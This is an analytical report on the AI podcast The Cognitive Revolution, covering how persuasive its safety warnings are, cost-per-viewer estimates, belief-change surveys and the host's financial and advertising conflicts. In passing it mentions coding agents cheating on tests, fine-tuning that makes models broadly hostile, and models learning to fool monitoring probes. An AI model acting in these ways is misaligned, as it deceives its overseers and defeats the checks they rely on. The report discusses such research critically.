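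The same trust makes Labenz's enthusiasm for products more persuasive. The family friend who disliked AI became less worried after hearing about his son's cancer treatment. That is only one person's reaction, but regular listeners also hear a lot of good news about AI from the host who warns them about it.

If trust in the host makes warnings more convincing, builders should respond more to an argument from Labenz than to the same argument from a stranger. If his enthusiasm influences them more than his warnings do, regular listeners should become keener to use AI but no more careful with it. Some people may become both keener and more careful. Labenz would probably welcome that, since he wants wide use of existing models and a halt to much larger ones, but a listener who wants to slow the whole industry would not.

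Builders have a reason to keep listening when the risks discussed are relevant to their work. A warning that fine-tuning can make a customer-service model hostile may affect a decision they have to make that week. Someone who has watched a coding agent cheat on a test may also find it easier to believe that a more capable system would cheat at something important. The objection is that builders then treat risk as one more industry topic, like cloud bills or hiring, and consider it dealt with once they have added a filter and bought a monitoring product.

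Supporters and sceptics of the format would both expect such listeners to run more tests and restrict what their agents can do. Only supporters would also expect some listeners to start asking whether laboratories can control much stronger models. A survey about only filters and tests couldn't show which side was right.

A mixed feed also introduces people to risks they would never have looked up, provided they don't skip the safety material. If they don't, they should finish safety episodes about as often as product episodes, and should stay for the safety chapter of a product interview. This should be the easiest dispute to settle, because Labenz could check the figures YouTube gives channel owners on how much of their videos people watch. He would still need to know who stayed, because the people who finish a safety episode may be the ones who already cared about safety.

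### Putting a price on attention

In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025) tried to estimate how much useful attention a donor's dollar buys. They wanted something like GiveWell, which compares charities by what they achieve with their money. They had a practical interest in the answer. Chen wrote that AI safety videos were among the most popular projects on Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, and that Manifund might do more in this area.

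Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, which they calculate like this:

Views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × message alignment

They then divide the total by the cost. The last three factors are matters of judgement. The values in this table give a rough reconstruction of the result for The Cognitive Revolution:

| Factor | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Views | Number of times people start a video | 23 per dollar |
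| Length | Running time in minutes | 90 |
| Share watched | Average fraction of the video that viewers play | 12% |
| Audience quality | Importance of reaching the average viewer, where 1 is a person chosen at random from the whole world | 6 |
| Fidelity | Importance of the message and how well it comes across, where 1 is the average Robert Miles safety video | 0.5 |
| Message alignment | Match with the message the evaluator most wants to spread, from −1 for the exact opposite to 1 for a perfect match | 0.8 |

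Audience quality is higher if viewers have influence or money, or are at a turning point in their careers. Abramovitch expected most scores to be between 1 and 10, but said an audience of only the US president might deserve a billion. A video scores 0.25 for fidelity if you would trade four minutes of someone watching it for one minute of them watching Miles.

Labenz confirmed that the show had cost about $500,000 over a couple of years, split evenly between production and his own pay. Abramovitch valued Labenz's time more highly, at $250,000 a year, which raised the two-year cost to $750,000. He then subtracted $500,000 of revenue, leaving a net cost of $250,000, but admitted that he didn't know the best way to treat a show that makes money.

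A dollar buys about 248 minutes of viewing, using the values in the table (23 × 90 × 0.12). The quality scores multiply to 2.4, which gives roughly 600 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch put good AI safety channels at around 150 to 300 and named The Cognitive Revolution among the most cost-effective.

The 600 is approximate. A reader who reworked the authors' spreadsheet calculated the views per dollar. The length is the median of eight episodes from autumn 2025, and the share watched is the figure Michaël Trazzi, host of the AI safety podcast The Inside View, reported for his own most popular podcasts. The audience and fidelity scores are Abramovitch's. The alignment score follows from Trazzi's complaint that the show's overall quality score was 12 times his own YouTube channel's 0.2.

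Changing a single input can make a very large difference:

| Change | Quality-adjusted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|
| None | 600 |
| Audience quality of 2 instead of 6 | 200 |
| Audience quality of 12, the score Miles received | 1,200 |
| Message alignment of −0.2 instead of 0.8 | −150 |
| 33% watched, the authors' usual assumption, instead of 12% | 1,600 |

A donor might get the negative result by deciding that the show's excitement about products does slightly more harm than its warnings do good, even with no change in the show or its audience. The result also depends on how revenue is treated, since dividing by the full $750,000 instead of the net $250,000 would cut it to a third.

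Two informed people can score the same channel very differently. Trazzi rated his own at 2.7, more than 13 times Abramovitch's figure. He also pointed out that The Cognitive Revolution had republished one of his interviews, so the same conversation could get very different scores in the two feeds. Different audiences could justify some of that gap, but it is harder to defend different fidelity scores for the same recording.

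The estimate also covers only YouTube. Labenz told Abramovitch that he gets more engagement from people who only listen, so the estimate leaves out much of the show's effect.

### What a minute of watching is worth

Trazzi also found errors in the data. Abramovitch had credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with all 17 million views on the institute's channel, though the podcast had about one million. Abramovitch confirmed this and said he was happy to take corrections. Trazzi also thought paid promotion bought viewers who seldom engage with a video, but Abramovitch answered that the cost already included advertising.

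Better data wouldn't answer the more basic objection that watching a video is not the same as learning from it. YouTube can report that someone played 40 minutes of an interview, but not whether they paid attention, understood it or believed it. One critic suggested that the authors had really measured the cost of a view. Another argued that the hundredth minute probably matters far less to a viewer than the first, so counting all minutes equally would make long podcasts look better than they are.

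Abramovitch agreed that minutes were a proxy for what donors want, such as serious thought, career changes or letters to the government. He defended longer programmes by asking when anyone had last acted because of a one-minute video. He also said that people often seem to need one to three years of contact with a set of ideas before they make a big career change. If so, a podcast could contribute to a decision long after the episode, and an immediate count of applications would miss it. It would also be hard to disprove that the podcast contributed, because by then the person will have read articles, changed jobs and talked to friends.

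80,000 Hours (2025) had the same difficulty valuing its videos. Its first long video, about the AI 2027 scenario, drew 8.9 million views and cost 11 cents, including staff time, per hour watched. A second, about Musk's Grok, cost 39 cents per hour. Viewers were less likely than the website's readers to belong to the intended audience and probably paid less attention, but they were less likely to have found 80,000 Hours another way. The organisation concluded that an hour of video could reasonably be worth anything from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour reading its website.

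If an hour of watching is worth a third of an hour's reading, 80,000 Hours' first video cost 33 cents for the equivalent of an hour's reading, but if it is worth a three-hundredth, the video cost $33. 80,000 Hours thought even the higher price compared well with its other programmes, so it made more videos despite the uncertainty. But it said it lacked good data on who was watching or whether the videos changed anyone's behaviour. An hour of The Cognitive Revolution could be worth anywhere from a three-hundredth to a third of an hour's reading. Its listeners have chosen a long technical interview, which suggests they are interested, but many may be listening while they do something else.

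Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, an invitation to aspiring video makers, gave similar attention figures. It promised about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar and called this "remarkable efficiency". The plan was to pay 20 people to make videos and podcasts for three months. The invitation also credited Miles with inspiring dozens of career changes, but gave no data. Abramovitch had heard from three people who said they worked in AI safety because of Miles. Both claims could be true, but only Abramovitch's is based on a count, and it relies on three people's memories of their own reasons.

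### Experiments on what people believe

An experiment can at least compare people's beliefs before and after they hear a warning. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 815 people in the United States, recruited through the research platform Prolific between January and May 2026. Of these, 97 read excerpts from three published articles about the dangers of AI, including one that compared its possible power to that of nuclear weapons. All the participants answered questions before and after reading, on subjects including losing control of AI, the value of safety testing and AI's effect on society.

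The researchers reported that the warnings had a "substantial effect" on people's views. The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems, and it made little or no difference whether these used ordinary technical terms or words that made the systems sound human.

This suggests that a host who talks about a model's "evil mode" won't change many opinions through the phrase alone, at least not right away. Hou and colleagues left open whether such language has an effect over months of repeated exposure, which is how podcast listeners hear it. Their participants were members of the general public who had to pass a reading test, while an engineer listening on the way to work may know much more about AI and pay much less attention.

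A public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026 was closer to a podcast in form. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

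Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people who completed surveys both before and after. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe if companies went largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The people who had heard least about the subject moved most:

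| Previous exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing about the subject before. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, so their average is weak evidence about experts in general. The pattern among the others suggests that a conversation changes the views of people who are new to the arguments most, which supports the case for unplanned listening. If most of Labenz's audience has followed AI risk for years, even a very good episode may not change many minds.

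The survey may not accurately measure the size of the change. It had no comparison group, so some people may have raised their estimates because they had just heard a talk arguing for a high one and could guess what the speaker hoped to see. About half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the matched results. Soares was also testing the effect of his own talk. The attendees had all chosen to come to an event about a book with an alarming title, which makes them quite unlike a founder who listens to a podcast for product news and might skip the safety chapter.

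About a quarter of the 89 people worked in a scientific field outside universities, which could include some engineers, but Kestin and Soares didn't report this group's results separately. They also asked about confidence, which rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, but this doesn't show that people understood the problem better.

Field recruited the people most like AI builders. The 111 respondents had taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in it for at least a year. Most were academics, and about 16% worked in industry. Field randomly gave each person one of four readings. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse of AI that didn't mention extinction.

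Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by a statistically significant amount. Respondents liked Russell's piece best, which fits the idea that readers are more receptive to authors with technical standing, but it didn't change their beliefs measurably more than the other readings did. One respondent complained that the assigned reading offered no evidence, only "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to extending trends from a graph into the future.

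This result suggests that a single article does little to persuade engineers, but it is weak evidence against podcasts. The reading took less than five minutes. Only 87 people continued from it to the final part of the survey, or about 22 per text if evenly divided, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The response rate was around 10%, and people with a strong interest in the subject may have been more likely to answer.

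Before reading, the industry respondents averaged 3.57 on the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, on a scale where 5 means strong agreement. The safety researchers averaged 1.57. Yet the industry group disagreed more than any other with the claim that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, averaging 1.86. The group had fewer than 20 people, but their answers fit both sides of the argument about practical relevance. Engineers like these might adopt Labenz's advice on testing and still consider Duvenaud's or Christiano's fears exaggerated.

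Field also found that people who knew the language of AI safety were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Among the rest, 41% agreed. Field suggests that some skepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. If so, a podcast that explains the research could reduce it. But worried people are also more likely to seek out such terms, and the sample included safety researchers who use them at work, so teaching the terms to unconcerned engineers may not make them more concerned.

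### Evidence of changed work

Changed beliefs don't necessarily lead to changed behaviour, even for Labenz. He takes the risk of catastrophe seriously but never bought the emergency equipment he had considered.

A builder might respond to an episode by testing a fine-tuned model on unrelated questions, removing an agent's access to a database, delaying a release or leaving for a job in safety. Many engineers can do the first two themselves. Few can do anything at work about Duvenaud's prediction that people will gradually lose control of the economy, so an episode about it might convince them completely without changing their code.

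The clearest count of actions comes from a May 2025 video with a much simpler request. The YouTube channel Siliconversations urged viewers to email their political representatives about AI, using a tool made by the campaign group ControlAI. Viewers sent at least 2,000 emails from no more than 80,000 views, or about one for every 40 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and the larger channel Rational Animations received 1.4 million views but reportedly produced far fewer emails.

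The request probably explains much of the difference. Siliconversations made the whole video about sending an email and said it would take 17 seconds. Builder podcasts usually don't ask for anything so specific. The Cognitive Revolution's notice about the MATS fellowship was an exception, but the fellowship takes 12 weeks, so a low number of applications wouldn't prove that the episodes had persuaded no one. Sending an email to a politician also isn't evidence of how someone builds software.

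The best anecdote about a listener acting on the show's safety material is that Gene Kim invited Labenz to speak at his event. The invitation may have mattered more than thousands of downloads if even a few companies in Kim's community added tests, but nobody has reported what they did after the talk.

A researcher could study this by asking a few hundred engineers how they test and restrict their AI systems, then randomly assigning half to listen to an episode on reward hacking and half to an ordinary product interview. Three months later, the researcher could look at the engineers' tests and permissions. Asking about the risks of much stronger models both before and after would show whether any new caution extended beyond their own products. The study would miss career changes that take years, but it would test whether listening changes how engineers build, which is the most important claim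 for a show with this audience. It also wouldn't require putting a value on engineers' attention.

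## What stakes do hosts have in what they cover, and does it show?

Nathan Labenz owns small stakes in companies whose founders he interviews, reads advertisements for other companies, relies on AI labs for guests and early access, and donates to AI safety. He has disclosed most of this somewhere, but not always in the introduction or notes of the relevant episode. These interests show most clearly in his warmth towards startups. They are harder to see in his treatment of the large labs. For example, he has aired criticism of Anthropic in an episode that also advertised its model.

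A host can have four kinds of interest in a subject, and each can bring knowledge as well as bias:

| Influence | Possible bias | Possible knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Need for access | Holding back criticism so that laboratories and guests keep coming back | Early use of new models and frank talks with the people who build them |
| Advertising income | Going easy on sponsors, or choosing guests from companies that can afford to advertise | Regular use of a sponsor's product |
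| Investment or employment | Favouring companies whose success would pay the host | Experience of what customers buy and what goes wrong |
| Commitment to a cause | Accepting alarming results too easily and asking allies fewer hard questions | Years of reading about risk and contacts among researchers |

A host can have more than one stake at once. Labenz's year of silence about his removal from OpenAI's red team protected both his access to OpenAI and his company's relationship with a supplier.

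### Labenz's other roles

A dual role is a second position that a host holds in the field the show covers. Labenz has had several:

| Date | Role |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2022 | Unpaid tester of GPT-4 for OpenAI |
| By November 2023 | Founder of Waymark, which OpenAI featured on its website as a customer |
| Early 2025 | Co-author, with a very small part, of the emergent misalignment paper |
| 2025 | Adviser on grants to AI safety organisations and other projects |
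| Autumn 2025 | Signatory of a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence |
| By January 2026 | Investor in Elicit, Goodfire and the AI Underwriting Company, and a scout for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz |
| By August 2026 | Donor to the AI Whistleblower Initiative |

OpenAI's story about Waymark also helps Labenz sell advertising. The story appears right after his name in the show's BuySellAds listing, as one of his credentials.

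In a January 2026 question-and-answer episode of The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz answered a listener's question about his investments. He and his wife mostly own index funds. He also belongs to an investment club with about a dozen school friends, who each pay in a couple of hundred dollars a month. The only stock he has recommended to them is Nvidia, which he said had since risen about eightfold.

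His startup investments are more relevant to the podcast. He put a few thousand dollars into Elicit, which makes AI tools for scientific research, because he admired its efforts to make a model's reasoning easy to check. He also invested in the interpretability company Goodfire and in the AI Underwriting Company, which wants to use audits and insurance to price AI risk. He said he might have donated to all three if they had been nonprofits.

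Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, invests Andreessen Horowitz's money in very young companies as a scout. He hardly considers the return when he invests his own money, but with the firm's he looks for businesses that could grow fast and also make AI safer. He hopes a few successes will persuade the firm that growth and safety go together.

Labenz's own stakes are probably too small to matter much financially. Marcus Abramovitch counted about $500,000 of revenue for the show over two years, so a $5,000 investment would have to grow fiftyfold to match one year's revenue. If money influences Labenz, it more likely comes from advertising. But an investor can also want a company to succeed because he believes in it and has said so publicly, however small his investment.

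### Interviewing a company he has invested in

Labenz said he had occasionally talked about his investments on the podcast, mostly when one of the companies came on. Six weeks later, on 5 March 2026, The Cognitive Revolution released his interview with Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire. He congratulated them on their new valuation and praised their "all-star research team". He also said a couple of Goodfire's large customers had found the company through its first appearance on his show, in August 2024.

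An interview on The Cognitive Revolution had brought business to a company in which the host, Labenz, owns shares. He didn't mention his stake in the introduction, and it wasn't in the show notes. Listeners did hear about another commercial relationship, because the introduction began with an advertisement for Granola, a note-taking app.

The host was enthusiastic about Goodfire's work but still raised the main objection to it, that a model may learn to fool the probe. The guests said they run the probe on a frozen copy of the model during training, which they hope makes it easier for the model being trained to stop making things up than to evade detection. They also conceded that their methods were immature and that developers probably shouldn't use them on the most powerful models yet. A host who only wanted to promote Goodfire would have had little reason to include this exchange.

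Balsam returned that summer to launch Silico, a research agent costing $1,000 a month. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Labenz cited a study suggesting that AI costs about 3% as much as human work, and used it to compare Silico with a researcher costing $30,000 a month. The comparison assumes that Silico does as much useful work as that researcher, which a buyer would need to check. Labenz's stake isn't in these show notes either.

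Labenz welcomed Elicit's founders even more warmly. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning* (2026), he said that few for-profit teams had been "as consistent and disciplined in pursuit of their mission" and that he hoped they would succeed. His investment in Elicit was again missing from both his introduction and the notes.

Labenz invested in Elicit because he already admired it, so he might have praised it just as much without owning any shares. Still, someone thinking of buying Elicit's product would want to know that the person recommending it was an investor, and one sentence in the introduction would be enough to tell them.

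### Commitment to safety is a stake too

Labenz's work for safety organisations could influence him at least as much as a few thousand dollars in shares. In 2025 he was one of six people on the main panel advising Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on grants. Each adviser estimated how much good extra money would do at each organisation, then revised the estimates after discussion. Tallinn decided how much weight to give each adviser and could adjust the final amounts. Recommended grants for the round totalled $34.33 million, including $14.97 million through Labenz's panel, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

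Several of the organisations in that round also appear on his podcast:

| Organisation | Total recommended | From Labenz's panel | Connection with the show |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $919,000 | $63,000 | Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, was a guest in August 2026 |
| GovAI, a research centre on AI governance | $756,000 | $0 | Advertiser in early 2026 |
| METR | $548,000 | $192,000 | Its investigation of OpenAI's agents was a subject in August 2026 |
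| MATS | $289,000 | $289,000 | Advertiser in December 2025, and the subject of an interview soon afterwards |

MATS is the closest parallel to a company that both advertises and supplies a guest. The Cognitive Revolution listed it as a sponsor of the December 2025 live show, and notices that month invited listeners to apply for its fellowship. Around the new year, the podcast released Labenz's interview with Ryan Kidd of MATS. Labenz's panel had recommended MATS's entire $289,000 grant. The fund didn't publish individual advisers' ratings, so Labenz may have argued for or against the grant.

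GovAI's advertisement ran in The Cognitive Revolution's *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*, next to one for the coding company Blitzy. Labenz's panel had recommended no grant for GovAI, so the overlap between grants and advertisements doesn't necessarily mean that he favoured an advertiser. He does know many of these organisations as an evaluator, which could help him ask which of their programmes work. It could also make him slow to ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere, since he helped decide where some of it went.

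As a co-author of the emergent misalignment paper, Labenz also has a stake in how people receive it. He clearly told listeners about his part in the research before he described the results, and took "basically zero credit" for it. His account was still simpler and more certain than the evidence justified.

Hosts who commit to a cause also risk criticism from allies. Labenz once posted that Nvidia had been one of the worst-performing stocks of 2022, which had surprised him. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, objected that he was treating AI like a sport instead of condemning it. He replied that he had signed the superintelligence statement and was more sympathetic to her cause than most people. He later told listeners that the exchange had left him indignant and a little averse to the cause. Another host might drop the product news in response to such criticism, which would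 lose the builders the show is meant to reach.

### What other hosts do for a living

The hosts of No Priors have the most obvious financial interest, because investing is their main business. Sarah Guo founded Conviction, a venture capital firm that backs AI startups, and Elad Gil has invested in many technology companies. They probably know more than most journalists about how AI companies raise money and find customers. They also have a reason to be pleasant to any founder who may want an investor, which a list of their current holdings wouldn't reveal.

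Some episodes of Latent Space open with the hosts' jobs. In an early one, *The End of Finetuning*, Alessio Fanelli introduced himself as a partner at Decibel Partners, a venture capital firm, and Shawn Wang as the founder of a startup. In 2025, Wang joined Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent. Working there would give him firsthand knowledge of why coding agents fail and a stake in how listeners judge Cognition's competitors.

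Dwarkesh Patel is an investor too. Mechanize, which builds environments for training AI agents, named him among its backers when it launched in 2025. Ege Erdil, one of its founders, later discussed superintelligence on Patel's show and was the less worried of the two guests. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo, disagreed with him, which is some protection against a slanted discussion but wouldn't help with a question that neither guest raised.

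The two hosts of Last Week in AI have different outside interests. Andrey Kurenkov works at a startup, while Jeremie Harris co-founded Gladstone AI, which has advised the US government on the national security risks of AI. Harris's company has more work if officials take those risks seriously, so he has a commercial interest in concern about AI, just as others can have one in enthusiasm for it. He is also well placed to explain how officials think about the risks.

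### Advertisements from Anthropic and Google

Anthropic advertised Claude on at least six episodes of The Cognitive Revolution between February and August 2026, including episodes on Goodfire, Elicit and MiniMax. MiniMax develops competing models, and a Claude advertisement interrupted its interview. Google promoted Gemini 3.1 Pro in the podcast's notes for Labenz's survey of AI for lawyers.

Anthropic and Google both advertised in The Cognitive Revolution's *Success without Dignity?*, an early 2026 episode in which Labenz was a guest on another podcast. In his introduction, Labenz said he was a bit more hopeful partly because the three companies at the frontier were "at least reasonably responsible actors". Two of the three were presumably Anthropic and Google, so he was praising the episode's sponsors.

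The timing suggests the advertisements didn't create this opinion. In 2023 Labenz told Rob Wiblin that he could hardly imagine a better set of companies leading the field, and the past sponsors named in his BuySellAds listing include no AI labs. But sponsorship could still make him slower to change his mind. In the same introduction, he also put the chance of an AI catastrophe at between 10% and 90%, which neither advertiser would have asked him to say.

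He also criticised the US Department of War's "attack on Anthropic" there. That could be a favour to a sponsor, or it could reflect a commitment to AI safety, because Anthropic was resisting unrestricted military use of its models. We can't separate the two influences from one remark. A better test would be his coverage of a case where safety and Anthropic's interests conflict, such as a serious failure at the company.

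In the sponsor notes for the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), Patel recommends Google's Gemini 3 in the first person, which goes further than an ordinary advertisement. He credits it with finding connections he hadn't anticipated and running small experiments for him "with zero bugs". The notes are labeled as sponsorship, but the recommendation depends on readers' trust in Patel as a researcher. If he later compares Google's models with a competitor's, some listeners will remember his praise but forget that Google paid for it.

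Advertisements spoken by the host have a similar effect. In one during the Elicit episode, Labenz said he had given his AI agents virtual payment cards from the financial company Mercury, with low limits and restrictions on what they could buy. The advertisement therefore included a useful precaution for anyone building an agent.

### The Blitzy interview

Blitzy sells software that writes code for large companies. In the January 2026 question-and-answer episode, its advertisement interrupted Labenz's explanation of emergent misalignment. The claim that Blitzy could speed up software development by 500% came after he described how training on flawed code could make a model "generally evil" and before he discussed possible remedies.

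Less than two weeks later, on 4 February, Labenz released an interview with Blitzy's founders, Brian Elliott and Sid Pardeshi. It ran for almost two hours, according to Stellar Moments' *Infinite Code Context* (2026). Near the beginning, Labenz told listeners that Blitzy had recently become a sponsor. He said this "technically" made it a sponsored episode, but that the conversation "absolutely stands on its merits".

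He also said he interviews sponsors because founders with a successful product are often willing to explain how it works, since the details convince customers that building their own version would be too hard. He said these interviews had often been among his favourites.

The first part of the interview supports him, because it contains information an engineer could use without buying anything. Elliott said that models perform worse well before their context window is full, sometimes when it is only 20% to 40% full, so developers should remove whatever the model doesn't need. Blitzy runs a second copy of a customer's application to see how its parts behave together, and some customers don't know how to start their own software. Elliott also told Labenz that his personal project, a searchable history of his emails and messages, would work at first and then get worse.

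But Labenz also repeated the company's main sales claim and made it sound stronger. In the January advertisement, Blitzy completes more than 80% of the work on a project and leaves people a plan for the rest. In his introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Infinite Code Context*, Labenz spoke of "more than 80% of major projects" being done autonomously. A listener could take this to mean that four projects in five need no human work. One chapter of the interview is called "Closing the last 20%", which fits the advertisement's more modest claim. Labenz ended the introduction by predicting that software leaders would think of projects they would love to test Blitzy on.

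It isn't clear whether "sponsored episode" meant that Blitzy paid for the interview or that it bought ordinary advertisements and then received an invitation. The BuySellAds listing offers advertisers a custom interview "with the client or influencer", at a price available on request, but it doesn't show whether Blitzy bought one. Labenz could have made this clear by telling listeners whether the payment covered the interview and whether Blitzy had any say over the questions.

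### Alex Turner's criticism of Google DeepMind

Labenz has hosted at least one critic of a large AI laboratory, which he would probably have avoided if advertisers controlled the show. On 17 August 2026, he and Prakash Narayanan interviewed Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind and published an essay explaining why. Turner's most serious accusation was against Demis Hassabis, who had led the company.

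According to The Cognitive Revolution, Turner began campaigning internally in February, after news broke that the US government was pressing Anthropic to allow unrestricted military use of its models. He persuaded Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic. He also wrote 25 pages of proposed contract terms for Google's military work. The terms would have required human judgment before AI used force in law enforcement, and limited AI surveillance analysis to people already under investigation. Turner said Hassabis passed the document to senior colleagues, who didn't read it until after Google signed.

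Hassabis had said publicly that DeepMind's principles had not changed. Turner called this a brazen lie because Hassabis had co-written the blog post that removed the relevant prohibitions. Turner did acknowledge that people can believe what is convenient. Hassabis was not a guest that week, so listeners heard only Turner's side.

The interview shows that Labenz would risk offending Google, which had advertised earlier in the year and might do so again. It doesn't show that he would air such criticism while Google was paying him, because the highlights episode's four sponsors were Diffusion, Granola, Deepgram and Claude.

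The risk was also smaller than it would have been a few months earlier. Turner's essay had been public since 15 July. Hassabis was already moving from chief executive to chairman, according to TLDR's *DeepMind CEO steps down, Jeff Dean's startup, Cloudflare OS* (2026). A week before the interview, *Fortune* had published Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026), which described DeepMind's troubles.

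Turner told a story favourable to Anthropic, a sponsor, in a segment that began less than half a minute after a Claude advertisement. But the same episode included criticism of Anthropic. Gleave listed organisations that had failed to notice their own agents misbehaving. The automatic transcript garbles one name, but it appears to be Anthropic, which found its problem only after reading about OpenAI's. He also thought it suspicious that companies' internal tests never seemed to rate a model as high risk. Labenz proposed limiting the gap between internal and released models, which would restrict Anthropic as well. These remarks are better evidence of independence than the Turner interview because they could hurt a company that was paying the show at the time.

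In Turner's case, Labenz's support for the cause was a more relevant stake than advertising. Labenz is a donor to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which had paid about $7,500 of Turner's legal fees. The donation was disclosed in the narration when Turner mentioned the group. Turner was also a visiting engineer at FAR.AI, which Gleave runs and which had been recommended in Labenz's grant round. A listener looking only for corporate influence would miss these ties. Within the programme, the main check on any influence these ties had was Narayanan, who defended the companies.

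### Research on advertisers and news coverage

Studies of newspapers and magazines can detect patterns that wouldn't show in a single interview. In *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (2006), Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz compared mutual funds' advertising with the recommendations in three personal finance publications and two national newspapers. The personal finance publications were more likely to recommend funds from companies that had advertised with them, even after the researchers accounted for differences between the funds. The newspapers showed no such pattern.

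Positive mentions brought more money into a fund, so advertisers benefited. Readers seem to have lost little, because the funds the publications would otherwise have recommended earned similar returns. Biased coverage can therefore do little harm, at least when the alternatives are about equally good. It could do more harm to a developer choosing between coding tools, because the tools may differ much more than the funds did.

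*Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie, Durante and colleagues, 2021) found that American newspapers gave less coverage to safety recalls by carmakers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. Competition for readers from other newspapers reduced the bias. Recalls happen whether or not a newspaper reports them, so researchers can measure what is missing from the coverage.

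A podcast for builders is more like a personal finance magazine than a national newspaper, since the companies it covers are also its most likely advertisers. The same person may also read the ads and conduct the interviews, jobs that newspapers usually separate. But a host who is mainly selling expertise could lose listeners by recommending a bad product. Neither study covered podcasts, so their results give a reason to look for bias but don't show how much there is. Both also used observed advertising instead of assigning it at random, so other factors could explain the results.

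A similar study of The Cognitive Revolution could compare how much time the show spends on incidents at each laboratory before and after that laboratory starts advertising on it. Many of the show notes already list sponsors and chapter times. But there are only a handful of laboratories, so one dramatic event, such as the Hugging Face break-in, could outweigh any effect of the advertising.

### What the disclosure rules require

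The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats an endorsement as potentially deceptive if the speaker doesn't disclose a connection that listeners wouldn't expect and that would affect how much they trust the endorsement. Such connections can include payment, free products, a job or part ownership. The FTC's Endorsement Guides, revised in 2023, call for a disclosure that people will easily notice and understand. If the endorsement is spoken, the disclosure should be spoken too, so a line in the show notes isn't enough.

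Labenz's spoken statement about Blitzy gave listeners the most important fact at the right time. His Goodfire and Elicit investments are harder to judge, because the FTC would have to consider whether his praise endorsed a product and whether such a small stake would matter to listeners. The FTC's guides, which explain how it applies the law against deceptive practices, don't set a dollar amount below which an investment stops mattering.

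The rules also mainly cover selling products. Labenz's grant advice and his signature on the superintelligence statement could affect how he interviews a safety researcher, but a listener who accepts an argument about AI risk hasn't bought anything, so disclosing that kind of stake is mostly up to the host.

Even when a host fully discloses a stake, listeners have to guess how much it affected the coverage. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. The effect may be weaker for podcast hosts because, unlike those advisers, they have a reputation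 to protect over hundreds of episodes.

Listeners also can't learn from a disclosure about interviews that never happened. Labenz told his audience that Blitzy was a sponsor, but he might not have invited a rival with a better product and no advertising budget.

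## What changes when an AI investor or AI company owns the podcast?

An owner has more power over a podcast than an advertiser does, because an owner can set the budget, replace the hosts or close the show. In April 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) bought Turpentine, the network where The Cognitive Revolution began. A year later OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily talk show about technology. Labenz has since given plenty of time to critics of both companies, but it isn't publicly clear whether Andreessen Horowitz has any control over his show. TBPN has been gentler with OpenAI, though it was already friendly to the industry before the sale.

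### Why a venture capital firm bought a podcast network

*Introducing Erik Torenberg* (Andreessen and Torenberg, 2025) announced the purchase on 21 April. Torenberg became a general partner, so he would invest the firm's money and also help run its media, including shows that interview founders. The announcement presented this as a strength, praising him for building media that "help founders and give an edge for investing". He and Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, had known each other since 2014 and had invested in many of the same companies, including Figma and Replit.

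Torenberg wrote in *Joining a16z* that "the shows will continue" and that he would have more resources to support their hosts. He also wanted to help independent creators find listeners and make money, on terms good enough that they would join even if they didn't need to, according to TBPN Digest's *Erik Torenberg joins Andreessen Horowitz as GP* (2025). A host who joined could own a show outright and still depend on the firm for income, so a list of what Andreessen Horowitz owns wouldn't show all its influence.

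In a post marking the first year of its media team, a16z said it advertises the team to founders when competing to invest in their companies. The team makes launch videos, edits founders' essays and promotes both on the firm's own channels, which include a podcast with a million downloads a month and an email newsletter with 250,000 subscribers. The firm credits these launches with bringing companies new contracts, longer waiting lists and more job applicants. It also complains that founders used to depend on newspapers and television programmes that could seriously harm them if annoyed.

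An investor that owns a podcast makes money when founders look interesting, so it has good reason to hire hosts who already find them interesting. It then doesn't have to tell those hosts what to say. Builders may still learn a lot from the interviews, because a founder who feels safe may explain a product in more detail, but they are less likely to hear a question that could damage an investment.

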